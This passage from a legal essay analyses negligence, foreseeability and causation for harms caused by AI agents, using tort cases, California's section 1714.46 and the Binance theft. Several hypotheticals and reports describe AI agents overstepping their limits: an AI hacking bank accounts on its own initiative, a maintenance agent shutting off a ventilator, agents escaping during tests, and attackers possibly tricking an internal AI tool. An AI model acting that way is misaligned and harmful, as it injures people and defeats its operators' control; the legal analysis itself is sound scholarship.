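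AI developers have more to gain than most defendants from a rule that the path to an injury must be foreseeable, because even the engineers who train an agent often can't say what it will do in a new situation. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds arguments based on this unpredictability in the work of several scholars, including Yavar Bathaee, who asked how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. The developer of an unpredictable agent will usually win if the injured person must show that the path was foreseeable, but unpredictability is a much weaker defence if only the kind of injury must be foreseeable.

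### Oil on water, a lamp and a cauldron

The leading cases are British, and two of them arose from the same fire. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship loading fuel in Sydney harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where the company Morts Dock had men welding. The manager stopped the work, then let it resume once he was satisfied that the oil would not burn. Two days after the spill, hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

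In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *Wagon Mound (No 1)*, Morts Dock sued a ship's operators over a fire and lost in the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia. The trial judge had found that the operators could not reasonably have known that the oil spilled from their ship would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the dock's slipways, and it did, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for the fire.

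Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide how narrowly to define a kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy explored it, and afterwards a lamp fell down the hole. Paraffin vapour from the lamp exploded, and the boy was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, but the boy won because the workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. In the judgment published by BAILII, Lord Reid calls the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

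The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. Someone at a factory accidentally knocked a cover into a cauldron of molten sodium cyanide. The splash hurt nobody. A minute or two later the heat broke down the cover's material, which nobody had known could happen, and the liquid erupted and burned a worker standing nearby. The court held that the employer had a duty to guard only against a splash, so the worker lost.

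The two results are hard to reconcile. Both victims were burned by something that everyone knew was dangerous, after an accident that nobody could have predicted in detail, but the judges in *Hughes* treated the harm as a burn and the judges in *Doughty* treated it as an explosion. Perhaps the cases differ because the danger of leaving lit lamps near children was obvious, whereas the employer in *Doughty* had no reason to think the cover was still dangerous once it had sunk. A digest of *Doughty v Turner Ltd* lists a 2004 Privy Council decision as doubting it, and Abungu notes that British courts often favour the claimant on this point when the injury is physical.

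The Privy Council considered the Sydney fire again in 1966, in *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, after the owners of two ships damaged at the wharf sued. This time the trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineers would have thought a fire possible but very unlikely. The Privy Council held the ship's operators liable because a reasonable engineer would not ignore even a small risk of serious damage without a good reason, and here the engineer only had to stop the spill.

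The evidence had changed partly because Morts Dock could not easily argue that anyone should have foreseen the fire. Its own men had gone on welding above the oil, and a plaintiff's own carelessness defeated the whole claim in New South Wales at that time. A hospital that sues the supplier of an AI agent would face a milder version of this problem. The more obvious it makes the danger sound, the harder it is to explain why it kept using the agent, although under comparative fault it would usually lose only part of its award.

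American courts mostly follow the approach in *Hughes*. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) gives the example of *Derdiarian v. Felix*, in which a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid, and he caught fire. He sued the contractor for leaving the site poorly protected, and the court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable. The contractor could be liable even if it had not anticipated the "precise manner of the event". Kowert expects the same defense to fail for AI developers, because courts will ask whether the misuse of an agent was foreseeable and give little weight to whether anyone predicted the agent's reaction.

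### The overdose described three ways

In the hospital example, a nine-year-old received more than twice the correct dose of a drug. Firm A supplied the prescription agent, firm B the dosing agent, and firm C the connector that passed on the child's weight. Suppose the family has proved carelessness and factual cause against all three firms, and the court only has to decide how to describe the harm.

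Neither *Hughes* nor *Derdiarian* requires a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events that led to the harm. Here, a child received an overdose because a connector misread pounds as kilograms, one agent did not compare weight with age, another had no upper limit for children's doses, and a pharmacist approved the order. Probably nobody at A, B or C had imagined that sequence, so if the law required the firms to have foreseen it, the family would lose against all of them.

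A shorter description is that a child received an overdose because hospital software passed on a wrong weight. Under this description, the family could probably get its claims against all three firms to a jury. Confusion between pounds and kilograms is a familiar hazard in children's medicine, and a firm that sells dosing software to hospitals should know about it. A court applying the Restatement's risk standard would probably choose a description about this general, because the danger of a wrong dose is the main reason for testing the connector.

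The broadest description is that an AI system's mistake injured a patient. Everyone could foresee that, including the company that trained the model B rents, even if that company has never heard of the hospital. If a court used this description, foreseeability would no longer limit who could be liable.

The middle level works well here because the harm is so obvious. Suppose instead that the pharmacist caught the overdose, but a scheduling agent read the same wrong weight and sent an adult's wheelchair, and the child slid out of it and broke an arm. If the risk that made C's conduct careless was wrong doses, the case resembles *Doughty* and C is not liable, but if it was care unsuited to the patient's size, the case resembles *Hughes* and C is liable. According to the Restatement's comments, no rule can determine the right level of generality.

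Kowert describes two methods that courts have used for such cases. Both build on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. Suppose that testing the connector on records kept in pounds would have cost C $5,000. The test would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $2 million overdose, an expected loss of $20,000, and a 0.01 percent chance of a $200,000 fall, an expected loss of $20.

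Under the "refocused-breach" method, a court asks whether the risk of a fall alone would have made it careless to skip the trial. It would not, because $5,000 is far more than $20, so the child with the broken arm loses. Under the "array-of-risks" method, C was already careless because of the overdoses, and the child only has to show that a fall was among the risks that made C's conduct careless. Kowert finds that courts are moving to the second method, under which many more harms count as foreseeable. The Iowa court used a method much like the second in the trampoline case.

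### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, argues that courts should resolve much of this uncertainty in favour of the injured person. He starts from the premise that engineers specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. In an example he takes from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine plans for water and beans to go in and coffee to come out, but does not consider where the beans come from.

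Abungu argues that developers' design decisions, which he calls "abstraction choices", produce both the opacity and the independence of AI agents. Developers could use decision trees or shallow neural networks, which are easier to understand. They prefer transformers, the large neural networks behind today's language models, because transformers perform better. They could also write down what an agent should do in each situation, but they often reward it for good results and let it find its own methods. Abungu concludes that a company that engineered this unpredictability should not be able to use it as a defence.

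Developers could reply that every serious company builds models this way. Abungu persuasively answers that courts have often found an entire industry's custom careless. Developers could also point to their spending on learning to interpret their models, but he regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first.

The objection that opacity comes with any system this complex is harder to answer. No decision tree could plan a holiday or write a large program, so for many uses the choice was between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu comes close to accepting this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are "inseparable from the benefits". Arguing that a firm should pay for a technology's risks because it chose to build the technology usually means arguing for strict liability, and he acknowledges that many of the reasons for strict liability apply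 here too.

Still, a plaintiff does not need a transparent alternative to defeat the unpredictability defence. A company that releases an agent knowing it cannot predict the agent's behaviour is like the workers who left lit lamps beside a manhole, who knew about the danger but did not foresee the explosion. The comparison is limited, because everyone knows how a lamp can hurt a child, while a general-purpose agent can hurt people in many ways that have little in common.

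### Why Abungu would change the duty stage

In an American negligence case, the judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, and the jury usually considers it when deciding breach and again when deciding proximate cause. Abungu would change only the law on duty, and only for claims against developers for personal injuries caused by their agents, where those agents can carry out several steps without supervision.

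His main reason is that a ruling of no duty ends the case before a jury hears it. How easily a judge can make that ruling depends on the state. Courts in Oregon effectively presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would keep that rule. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska begin with a presumption of duty but allow strong policy reasons to override it. He would limit those reasons to extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security.

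He would make the largest change in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. There he proposes a fixed category: developers should foresee any personal injury to anyone that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of their agents. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.)

Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the case-by-case approach, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. A judge who agreed could end the case without a trial. Under Abungu's category, the judge would ask only whether the death resulted from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The developer could then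 argue to a jury that it had taken reasonable care, or that this death was too remote.

He also thinks a general rule suits duty better than the later stages. Duty is a question of law, so a judge can set a rule for future cases, whereas breach and proximate cause depend on evidence that varies from one accident to the next. Kentucky's experience gives him some support, since according to Abungu its courts moved towards categories largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims.

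His claim that proximate cause needs no reform is less convincing. By his own account, a plaintiff can lose at that stage because the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, and the scheduling agent's developer would make that argument. His proposal might therefore move the dispute from the judge to the jury without changing the result. Even that would help plaintiffs, because a claim that can reach a jury settles for more money.

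Two of the older cases he cites also suggest that juries and courts can accept very strange chains of events, since both courts held the injury foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it hit a passenger. In the other, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which killed someone while workers were removing the taxi.

The proposal fits a pipeline less well than a single agent. In the overdose case, B's agent calculated correctly but used the wrong weight. The failure was in C's connector, which is not an agent. A judge might stretch "malfunction" to cover B, but C would still face the old case-by-case inquiry, even though the case against C is the clearest.

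### Changing the later stages, or leaving them alone

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also argues for strict liability for some AI harms, would relax the foreseeability requirement for proximate cause. As Abungu describes the proposal, a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the particular harm. Weil's rule would resolve the argument that an interaction was unexpected, which Abungu leaves for the jury. In New York, the heart patient's family might need Abungu's reform to get a trial and Weil's to win it. Weil's is riskier for developers because proximate cause is the last element at which a court can exclude a remote injury.

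Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees much less need for change, because negligence law already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. Anyone who uses an AI system knows that it will sometimes be wrong, and can tell from its task what harm a mistake could cause. A diagnostic tool may misread a scan, for example, and a self-driving car may crash. A firm that relies on an agent therefore takes a recognisable risk, and the court should ask whether doing so was reasonable, given the task and the level of supervision.

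Herbosch's argument works better for deployers than for developers. A hospital that uses an agent to calculate doses knows what harm a wrong dose can do, whatever caused the agent's error. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether customers will use it for doses, payments or travel bookings. Herbosch bases the analysis on systems limited to specific tasks and concedes that more capable AI could make even the kind of harm unpredictable. Agents that do many kinds of work have already weakened the assumption that systems are limited in this way, though a developer can still list the more obvious dangers of each kind of work it advertises.

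Ramakrishnan treats the variety of things these models can do as a reason to keep negligence. A general duty of reasonable care can cover accidents that a more specialised rule would miss, and it lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. But Ramakrishnan would modify negligence to make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a serious crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find the developer careless without other evidence of what it had done wrong. This would help a plaintiff who cannot discover why an agent failed. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, so the court would still have to decide how generally to describe what the developer had to foresee.

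Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Foreseeability makes this problem worse, because a company that has studied a danger and written a report about it can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable.

### What each firm knew about its system

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, puts that incentive at the centre of the problem. Ordinary people predict AI behaviour badly, partly because they expect a system that talks like a person to act like one. Developers could learn more through testing, but they have little reason to look for unfavourable results or to publish them. Rane therefore wants courts to ask whether each party acted responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies.

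Rane proposes two presumptions to stop developers from benefiting from ignorance. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of hurting someone. A company could rebut these presumptions with evidence such as published studies of the system's behaviour, independent tests on realistic uses, and a review before anyone used the system for a new purpose. Courts would also ask who had supplied the test data and whether the company had removed embarrassing results.

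Rane applies this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software was not prepared for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Rane then imagines a car that had learned to avoid most jaywalkers but not red-haired ones. The company could correctly say that nobody would have foreseen a danger to red-haired jaywalkers in particular. Under Rane's approach, the court would look at how the company had tested the car on pedestrians and would not excuse the company merely because it had never discovered the flaw.

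The presumption against risky uses goes too far. A hospital would have to begin its defence by justifying its use of AI at all, even for a task that the AI did more safely than its doctors. Rane is also wrong that the main closed-model companies publish no behavioural tests, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all release safety results with major models. A label saying that a car was driving itself would do little for someone crossing a road at night, yet Rane suggests that a company could shift some responsibility to a pedestrian with a warning such as this.

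But for a pipeline, asking what each party knew is more useful than asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, because a jury could use differences in knowledge to assign shares of fault. In the overdose case, C knew whether it had ever tried its connector on records in pounds. B knew whether its agent would accept any weight it received, A knew whether it had set a maximum dose for children, and the hospital knew what its pharmacists could see on the screen. A jury could make the same comparison between separate firms in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where some staff had seen agents escape before the tests resumed.

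### Whether broad categories go too far

One objection to Abungu's category is that nearly every injury involving an agent results from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Abungu responds to a related criticism from the attorney Dilan Esper and the law professor Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent harms nobody can foresee is unfair and produces no extra care, because nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger. Abungu replies that his proposal still requires foreseeability for breach and proximate cause. He adds that it might encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models, and would help injured people get a remedy.

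His reply works for duty, because drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road without being liable for every accident. But if a court accepts an equally broad category at proximate cause, it has no later stage at which to narrow it. Weil's approach therefore needs a limit, and so does Herbosch's if a court defines the category loosely.

The risk standard can supply one, because it ties the description of the harm to what made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a developer releases a household agent without testing whether it gives dangerous medical advice, and one night the agent turns on a stove and starts a fire that injures the sleeping resident. The medical tests would not have revealed the stove fault, but they would have delayed the release past that night, so skipping them was a but-for cause of the fire. The injury also falls within Abungu's category. The developer should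 still not be liable for skipping the medical tests, because a stove fire was not among the dangers that made skipping them careless. The resident would need to show that the developer was also careless about the stove.

Another objection is that broad foresight does not help divide fault. If everyone in the overdose case could foresee that an AI mistake might hurt a patient, foreseeability does not help the jury decide who should pay more. This is a fair criticism of using foreseeability alone, but juries can already divide responsibility under comparative fault. Kowert expects them to reduce a developer's share when a later human act contributed to the harm, rather than release the developer altogether.

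However, a broad category of harm can also keep the company that trained the model in the case. If the jury gives that company 5 percent of the fault, it may still have to pay the entire award in a state with full joint and several liability. How broadly the harm is defined can therefore matter more to a rich developer than its share of the fault would suggest. Abungu answers the related worry about innovation by noting that his proposal covers only personal injury and that careful developers could still defend themselves on breach. Those limits do less for a developer that made a small mistake far from the injury.

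The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI could give courts a common approach. Its Principles can recommend rules that courts have not yet adopted, so they could offer more guidance than the Restatement does on how specifically a developer must foresee the harm.

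## Whether an AI system's own choice breaks the chain

Even when a harm is of a foreseeable kind, a defendant whose AI agent caused it can still argue that nobody told the agent to do it. Tort law has often released a careless person from liability when someone else's free choice came between the carelessness and the injury, and agents now make many choices that no person makes for them. California barred this argument by statute in 2025, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), had found no example of a defendant winning with it.

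### What the California statute bars

Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that the plaintiff blames for a harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, relies on this section.

The word "used" makes the section broad enough to cover both a hospital with a prescription agent and someone at home who asks an assistant to book a holiday. In its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to reach everything from search engines to the most advanced models, in any kind of civil case. A company that only resells an agent, or rents out the computers it runs on, could argue that it neither developed, modified nor used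 the agent.

Subsection (c) preserves every other defence. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. An earlier version of the bill contained only the ban. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in response. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to include that reassurance.

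One sentence in the legislative record points the other way. The California State Assembly's final analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), warns that defendants may argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Plaintiffs will no doubt quote that sentence, but it looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly's judiciary committee had written it by early May 2025, about four months before the amendment, and the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability.

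A developer may not argue to a jury that the agent's decision relieves it of responsibility, but it may argue that the agent had never done anything similar and that no sensible test would have revealed the problem. Much the same evidence supports both arguments. The agent's independence can help to show that the developer was careful, or that the harm was too remote, but it is not an excuse by itself.

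The Assembly's own example suggests that this changes little in an ordinary case. A company doesn't test how its navigation software handles construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and hits a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian wins by proving the poor testing, whatever the AI "decided". But the pedestrian would very probably have won without the bill, because the skipped tests were meant to prevent this kind of accident.

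### The overdose under section 1714.46

Suppose the hospital overdose, which began when firm C's connector misread the child's weight, happened in California. Suppose also that firm A's prescription agent had chosen firm B's dosing agent on its own from an online marketplace, and that B's agent could have asked for the child's age but didn't.

B cannot avoid liability by arguing that its agent chose to skip the question. It can argue that the connector would not have passed on the age anyway, which is a point about factual cause, or that careful testing would not have revealed the agent's tendency to skip the question. It can also ask the jury to assign most of the fault to C, for the wrong weight, and to the hospital, for the pharmacist's approval.

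Firm A cannot blame its own agent's free choice of supplier. It probably can't blame the autonomy of firm B's agent either, because firm A used that agent by delegating work to it. Firm A can still argue that firm B was careless, and the jury can assign firm B a percentage of the fault. The jury should not assign a percentage to either agent, since subsection (c) refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and an agent has no legal existence of its own.

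The statute seems to cover the other two firms but not C, which has the weakest case on the facts. The section defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a connector that converts data by a fixed rule probably does not qualify. If C did not develop, modify or use any AI, the ban does not apply to it, and C may argue that B's agent autonomously caused the overdose. That argument is unlikely to succeed under the ordinary law, because the main danger of sending a wrong weight is that an agent will act on it.

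### Why a free choice might break the chain

The argument that California banned has a respectable origin in the traditional principle that a later person's free choice can end an earlier person's responsibility. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described this principle in their book *Causation in the Law*. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) quotes their wording, in which "the free, deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" breaks the connection when that person means to exploit the situation that the defendant created.

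Suppose a builder leaves a ditch uncovered and a stranger deliberately pushes a pedestrian into it. On the traditional view, the push relieves the builder of liability, but if the stranger bumped into the pedestrian carelessly, both are liable. A waiter who freely carries a poisoned cup to a customer does not relieve the poisoner of liability, because the waiter doesn't know about the poison. Under the current Restatement, whether the later act breaks the chain depends only on whether it was among the risks that made leaving the ditch uncovered careless, though Abrams notes that courts still disagree about this.

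An AI agent that finds its own way to complete a task can resemble the stranger at the ditch, and its owner would benefit if courts accepted the comparison. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, warns that if AI can count as an intervening agent, using it would have "liability-avoiding effects". A business that sends an employee to collect debts is liable for the employee's wrongs. If it used an AI agent instead, it could argue that the agent's free choice broke the chain, leaving the victim with a claim against software that owns nothing. The business would have a stronger defence if it supervised the agent less.

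Jurors might well accept such a defence, and the jury usually decides whether an act is superseding. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 people to read a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI, on its own initiative, hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. In a second study, where the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. People seem to give an AI's choice of method much of the weight that Hart and Honoré gave to a free human act.

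But the effect mostly helps users. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its safety tests, participants rated the developer and the AI as about equally causal. The user's rating fell and the AI's hardly changed. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, also lowered the user's rating, from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. A firm that only used a pipeline could therefore gain by describing it to a jury as having as many components as possible.

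The raters read one short story at home, without lawyers or a judge's instructions, and the comparison between one component and two relies on separate groups from separate studies. Even so, the ratings suggest the California ban has some value. Judges might have rejected the autonomy argument as a matter of law even without the ban, but the ban also stops lawyers from making it to jurors who may find it natural.

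### England without a statute

English law has no equivalent of section 1714.46, and a stranger's deliberate act still often shields an earlier wrongdoer from liability. In May 2026, HSF Kramer's *Litigation Notes* reported a Court of Appeal decision that fraudsters had broken the chain of causation in a contract case, and described this as the normal effect of a third party's voluntary act. So it matters more in England whether an AI system's act counts as voluntary.

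The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has tried to predict what the courts will do. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is non-binding guidance on harms that nobody intended. The earlier draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this meant its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its users have limited control over what it produces.

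In that draft, the taskforce treated whether an AI tool's autonomous act breaks the chain as a novel question. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) notes that if it does, the tool's maker may escape liability. But according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce predicts in its final statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. A plausible reason is that a user with little control has few chances to do anything wrong, and the developer's decisions account for more of what happened.

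The prediction does not guarantee that a victim will recover anything. The Law Gazette reported that the taskforce also expects that "liability gaps" may appear, because causation is hard to prove when an autonomous system made the decision. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that, in the taskforce's view, independent criminals who misuse an AI do break the chain. The taskforce needs some reason why a free human choice can release an English developer from liability when a machine's free choice tends to count against the developer.

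### When the nearer cause cannot owe damages

Abrams, a legal philosopher and former research fellow at New York University, thinks courts should begin with the injury and work backwards through the chain of causes, asking at each one whether the person responsible for it would be liable to the victim. In his view, courts create confusion when they begin with the defendant's act and ask how far its effects extend.

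Someone who deliberately harmed the victim absorbs all of the responsibility, and the court looks no further back. Someone who was merely careless may absorb only part of it. Someone who did nothing wrong absorbs none, so the court moves to the cause before that. On this account, when judges call a chain broken, they mean that no responsibility is left to pass on.

In the eighteenth-century English case *Scott v. Shepherd*, harm passed through several people much as it can pass through a pipeline of AI agents. Shepherd tossed a lit firework into a crowded market. Willis threw it away to protect himself, then Ryal threw it again, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court excused Willis and Ryal, and so held Shepherd responsible for the injury.

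An AI agent is like Willis and Ryal in this respect, except that the law would never hold it liable, however badly it behaved. Abrams distinguishes between a wrongdoer who has no money and one who lacks the legal capacity to be liable. Responsibility still stops with a penniless attacker, although the law may sometimes make an earlier wrongdoer pay as a guarantor. If the attacker lacks legal capacity, the court looks further back along the chain for someone responsible. A machine that cannot owe damages falls in the second category, no matter how freely or cleverly it acted.

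In the overdose case, a court using this method would start with the nurse, who, like the waiter with the cup, acted in good faith. A careless pharmacist would bear part of the responsibility, B's agent would bear none, and the rest would pass back to whichever firms had themselves been careless. This result is close to the one under section 1714.46, but it does not need a statute.

The theory does not make a firm liable just because the machine cannot be. Abrams requires that the earlier party's conduct would have made it liable if it had caused the injury directly. If every firm took reasonable care, no firm is liable and the child's family bears the loss. The legal scholar Pinchas Huberman raises the same possibility about machines that learn, whose harms may not be traceable to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user. This gap in liability comes from the requirement of fault,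 and letting the machine's act break the chain would widen it.

The theory also gives a reason to be wary of proposals to make AI agents legal persons. An agent with legal capacity but no money could bear the responsibility in place of others and pay nothing, unless the law also made someone its guarantor.

Developers would still have reason to like Abrams's approach, because it favors them when the nearer cause is a reckless person. In 2015 a driver in Georgia who was using Snapchat's speed filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video, hit another car at 107 miles per hour. The injured man sued Snapchat, arguing that the filter encouraged speeding. Georgia's Supreme Court let the case continue, reasoning that a careful manufacturer might have foreseen the danger. Abrams would trace the cause no further back than the driver, who chose freely and culpably to speed. That result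 is hard to reconcile with the Restatement or the Colorado taxi case, so courts may accept his account of why a machine does not break the chain but not all the conclusions he draws from it about people.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known attempt to separate a company from its AI came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to ask before the flight, and it refused to pay. It argued that he should have followed a link from the chatbot to the correct policy. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

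The case was one of the main examples used to support the California bill. The Senate committee reproduced a BBC report that said the airline had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". But in the passage of the decision that the Assembly's privacy committee quotes, the description of the chatbot as a separate entity comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

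The airline in *Moffatt* hardly made the autonomy argument, and the tribunal dismissed it briefly. The law firm Jones Walker adds that the ruling does not bind American courts and came from a simple dispute over misleading a consumer. The dispute involved one company, one chatbot and a customer who acted on what he read. Rivers's reasoning about the website is also less helpful when an agent leaves its owner's website and acts on other people's systems. *Moffatt* is good evidence of how a sensible adjudicator reacts to the argument, but it does not show how a court should rule when one firm's agent hires another firm's agent and the second agent hurts somebody.

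### When an agent's act might still supersede

The autonomy argument is much stronger when the defendant has no connection with the agent. Suppose C's connector has another defect that sometimes makes it flood the hospital's network with repeated requests. One night this happens, and another company's maintenance agent tries to relieve the network by shutting down equipment, including a ventilator, which injures the patient. C's conduct is a but-for cause of the injury, but it was careless because it risked late or missing records.

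If the maintenance company's human engineer had deliberately switched off the ventilator, C would have a strong argument that this was a superseding act. It would be strange for C to lose that defense because the company had replaced its engineer with an agent. The usual objection is that the victim would be left with a claim against a machine, but this has less force here because the victim can still sue the maintenance company and the hospital. A court could treat the agent's act as the company's own for this purpose, and then ask whether it should release C.

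Section 1714.46 does not rule out that approach, since C did not develop, modify or use the maintenance agent. One serious difficulty is that the maintenance company would be vicariously liable for its engineer's wrongs, but perhaps not for its agent's. If the company was careful and vicarious liability does not apply, releasing C could leave the patient without compensation, so a court might reasonably be slower to release C.

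A developer could similarly argue that its own agent's behaviour was like a freak natural event. Extraordinary natural events can also be superseding causes, as in the Colorado court's example of lightning that strikes a rescuer. The California ban probably does not bar this argument, because the argument relies only on how bizarre the agent's behaviour was, not on the agent's freedom.

But lightning comes from outside, whereas the developer built the agent and sold it because it could work unsupervised. If Abungu is right, the developer also chose the kind of design that made the agent unpredictable. The comparison should rarely succeed, and mostly where the developer was careless about something unrelated to the harm, as with the household agent's stove fire and the skipped medical tests. In those cases the risk standard already protects the developer, so the court does not have to decide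 whether the agent chose anything.

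## The Binance theft and crimes committed through an AI tool

A machine's choice should rarely break the chain of causation, but there is a stronger case for saying that a human criminal's choice does. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools to get further into its systems. Any firm facing liability for a theft like this will blame the thieves. Whether that defense succeeds depends mostly on what made the firm's own conduct careless.

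### Five months of preparation

The FBI soon attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI also blames the group for taking $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026. North Korea denies the Binance theft.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him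 through several rounds of interviews at a company that did not exist. The coding test they sent him contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. They took 233 million XRP in the first four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

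Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps, such as a fake recruiter and an overly broad permission, were classic and that "none of it required a model". Greig quotes an analyst who said that even the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation under human supervision.

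News accounts of the incident report do not explain what the AI tool did. The attackers may have used it as the engineer would have, or they may have tricked it into doing something its owner had forbidden. Binance's chief executive said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so it may be hard to prove in court which of these happened.

### When a crime relieves the earlier wrongdoer

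Many courts still cite the second Restatement's sections on crime, 448 and 449. Under section 448, a crime is a superseding cause if the defendant's carelessness merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that the opportunity might arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if its likelihood was one of the hazards that made the conduct careless.

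A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because a lock is meant to keep burglars out. But if a plumber floods a flat and a thief robs the owner at the hotel she moves to, the plumber has a good argument that he isn't liable for the robbery.

Section 19 of the current Restatement applies the same idea to breach. Conduct can be careless *because* it foreseeably allows someone else to misbehave. A plaintiff who proves that kind of carelessness has usually also answered the superseding-cause argument.

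The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied this reasoning to stolen data in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves broke into the computers of UPMC, a hospital group, took the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees, and used some of those details to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data without proper encryption, firewalls or password controls. UPMC argued that it had no duty to protect them from criminals. The court disagreed because UPMC had collected the data itself and, on the employees' account, stored it in a way that invited this kind of theft. It also held that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. The case was at an early stage, so the employees still had to prove that UPMC had been careless and that better security would have kept the thieves out.

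Two older California cases show that liability also depends on how dangerous the stolen thing is. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left her key in the ignition, and a thief drove off and injured a motorcyclist. The California Supreme Court held that she was not liable. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held a contractor liable after drunken young men started an unlocked bulldozer, could not stop it, and let it run downhill into a house. A bulldozer tempts people who don't know how to control it, and it does far more damage than a car.

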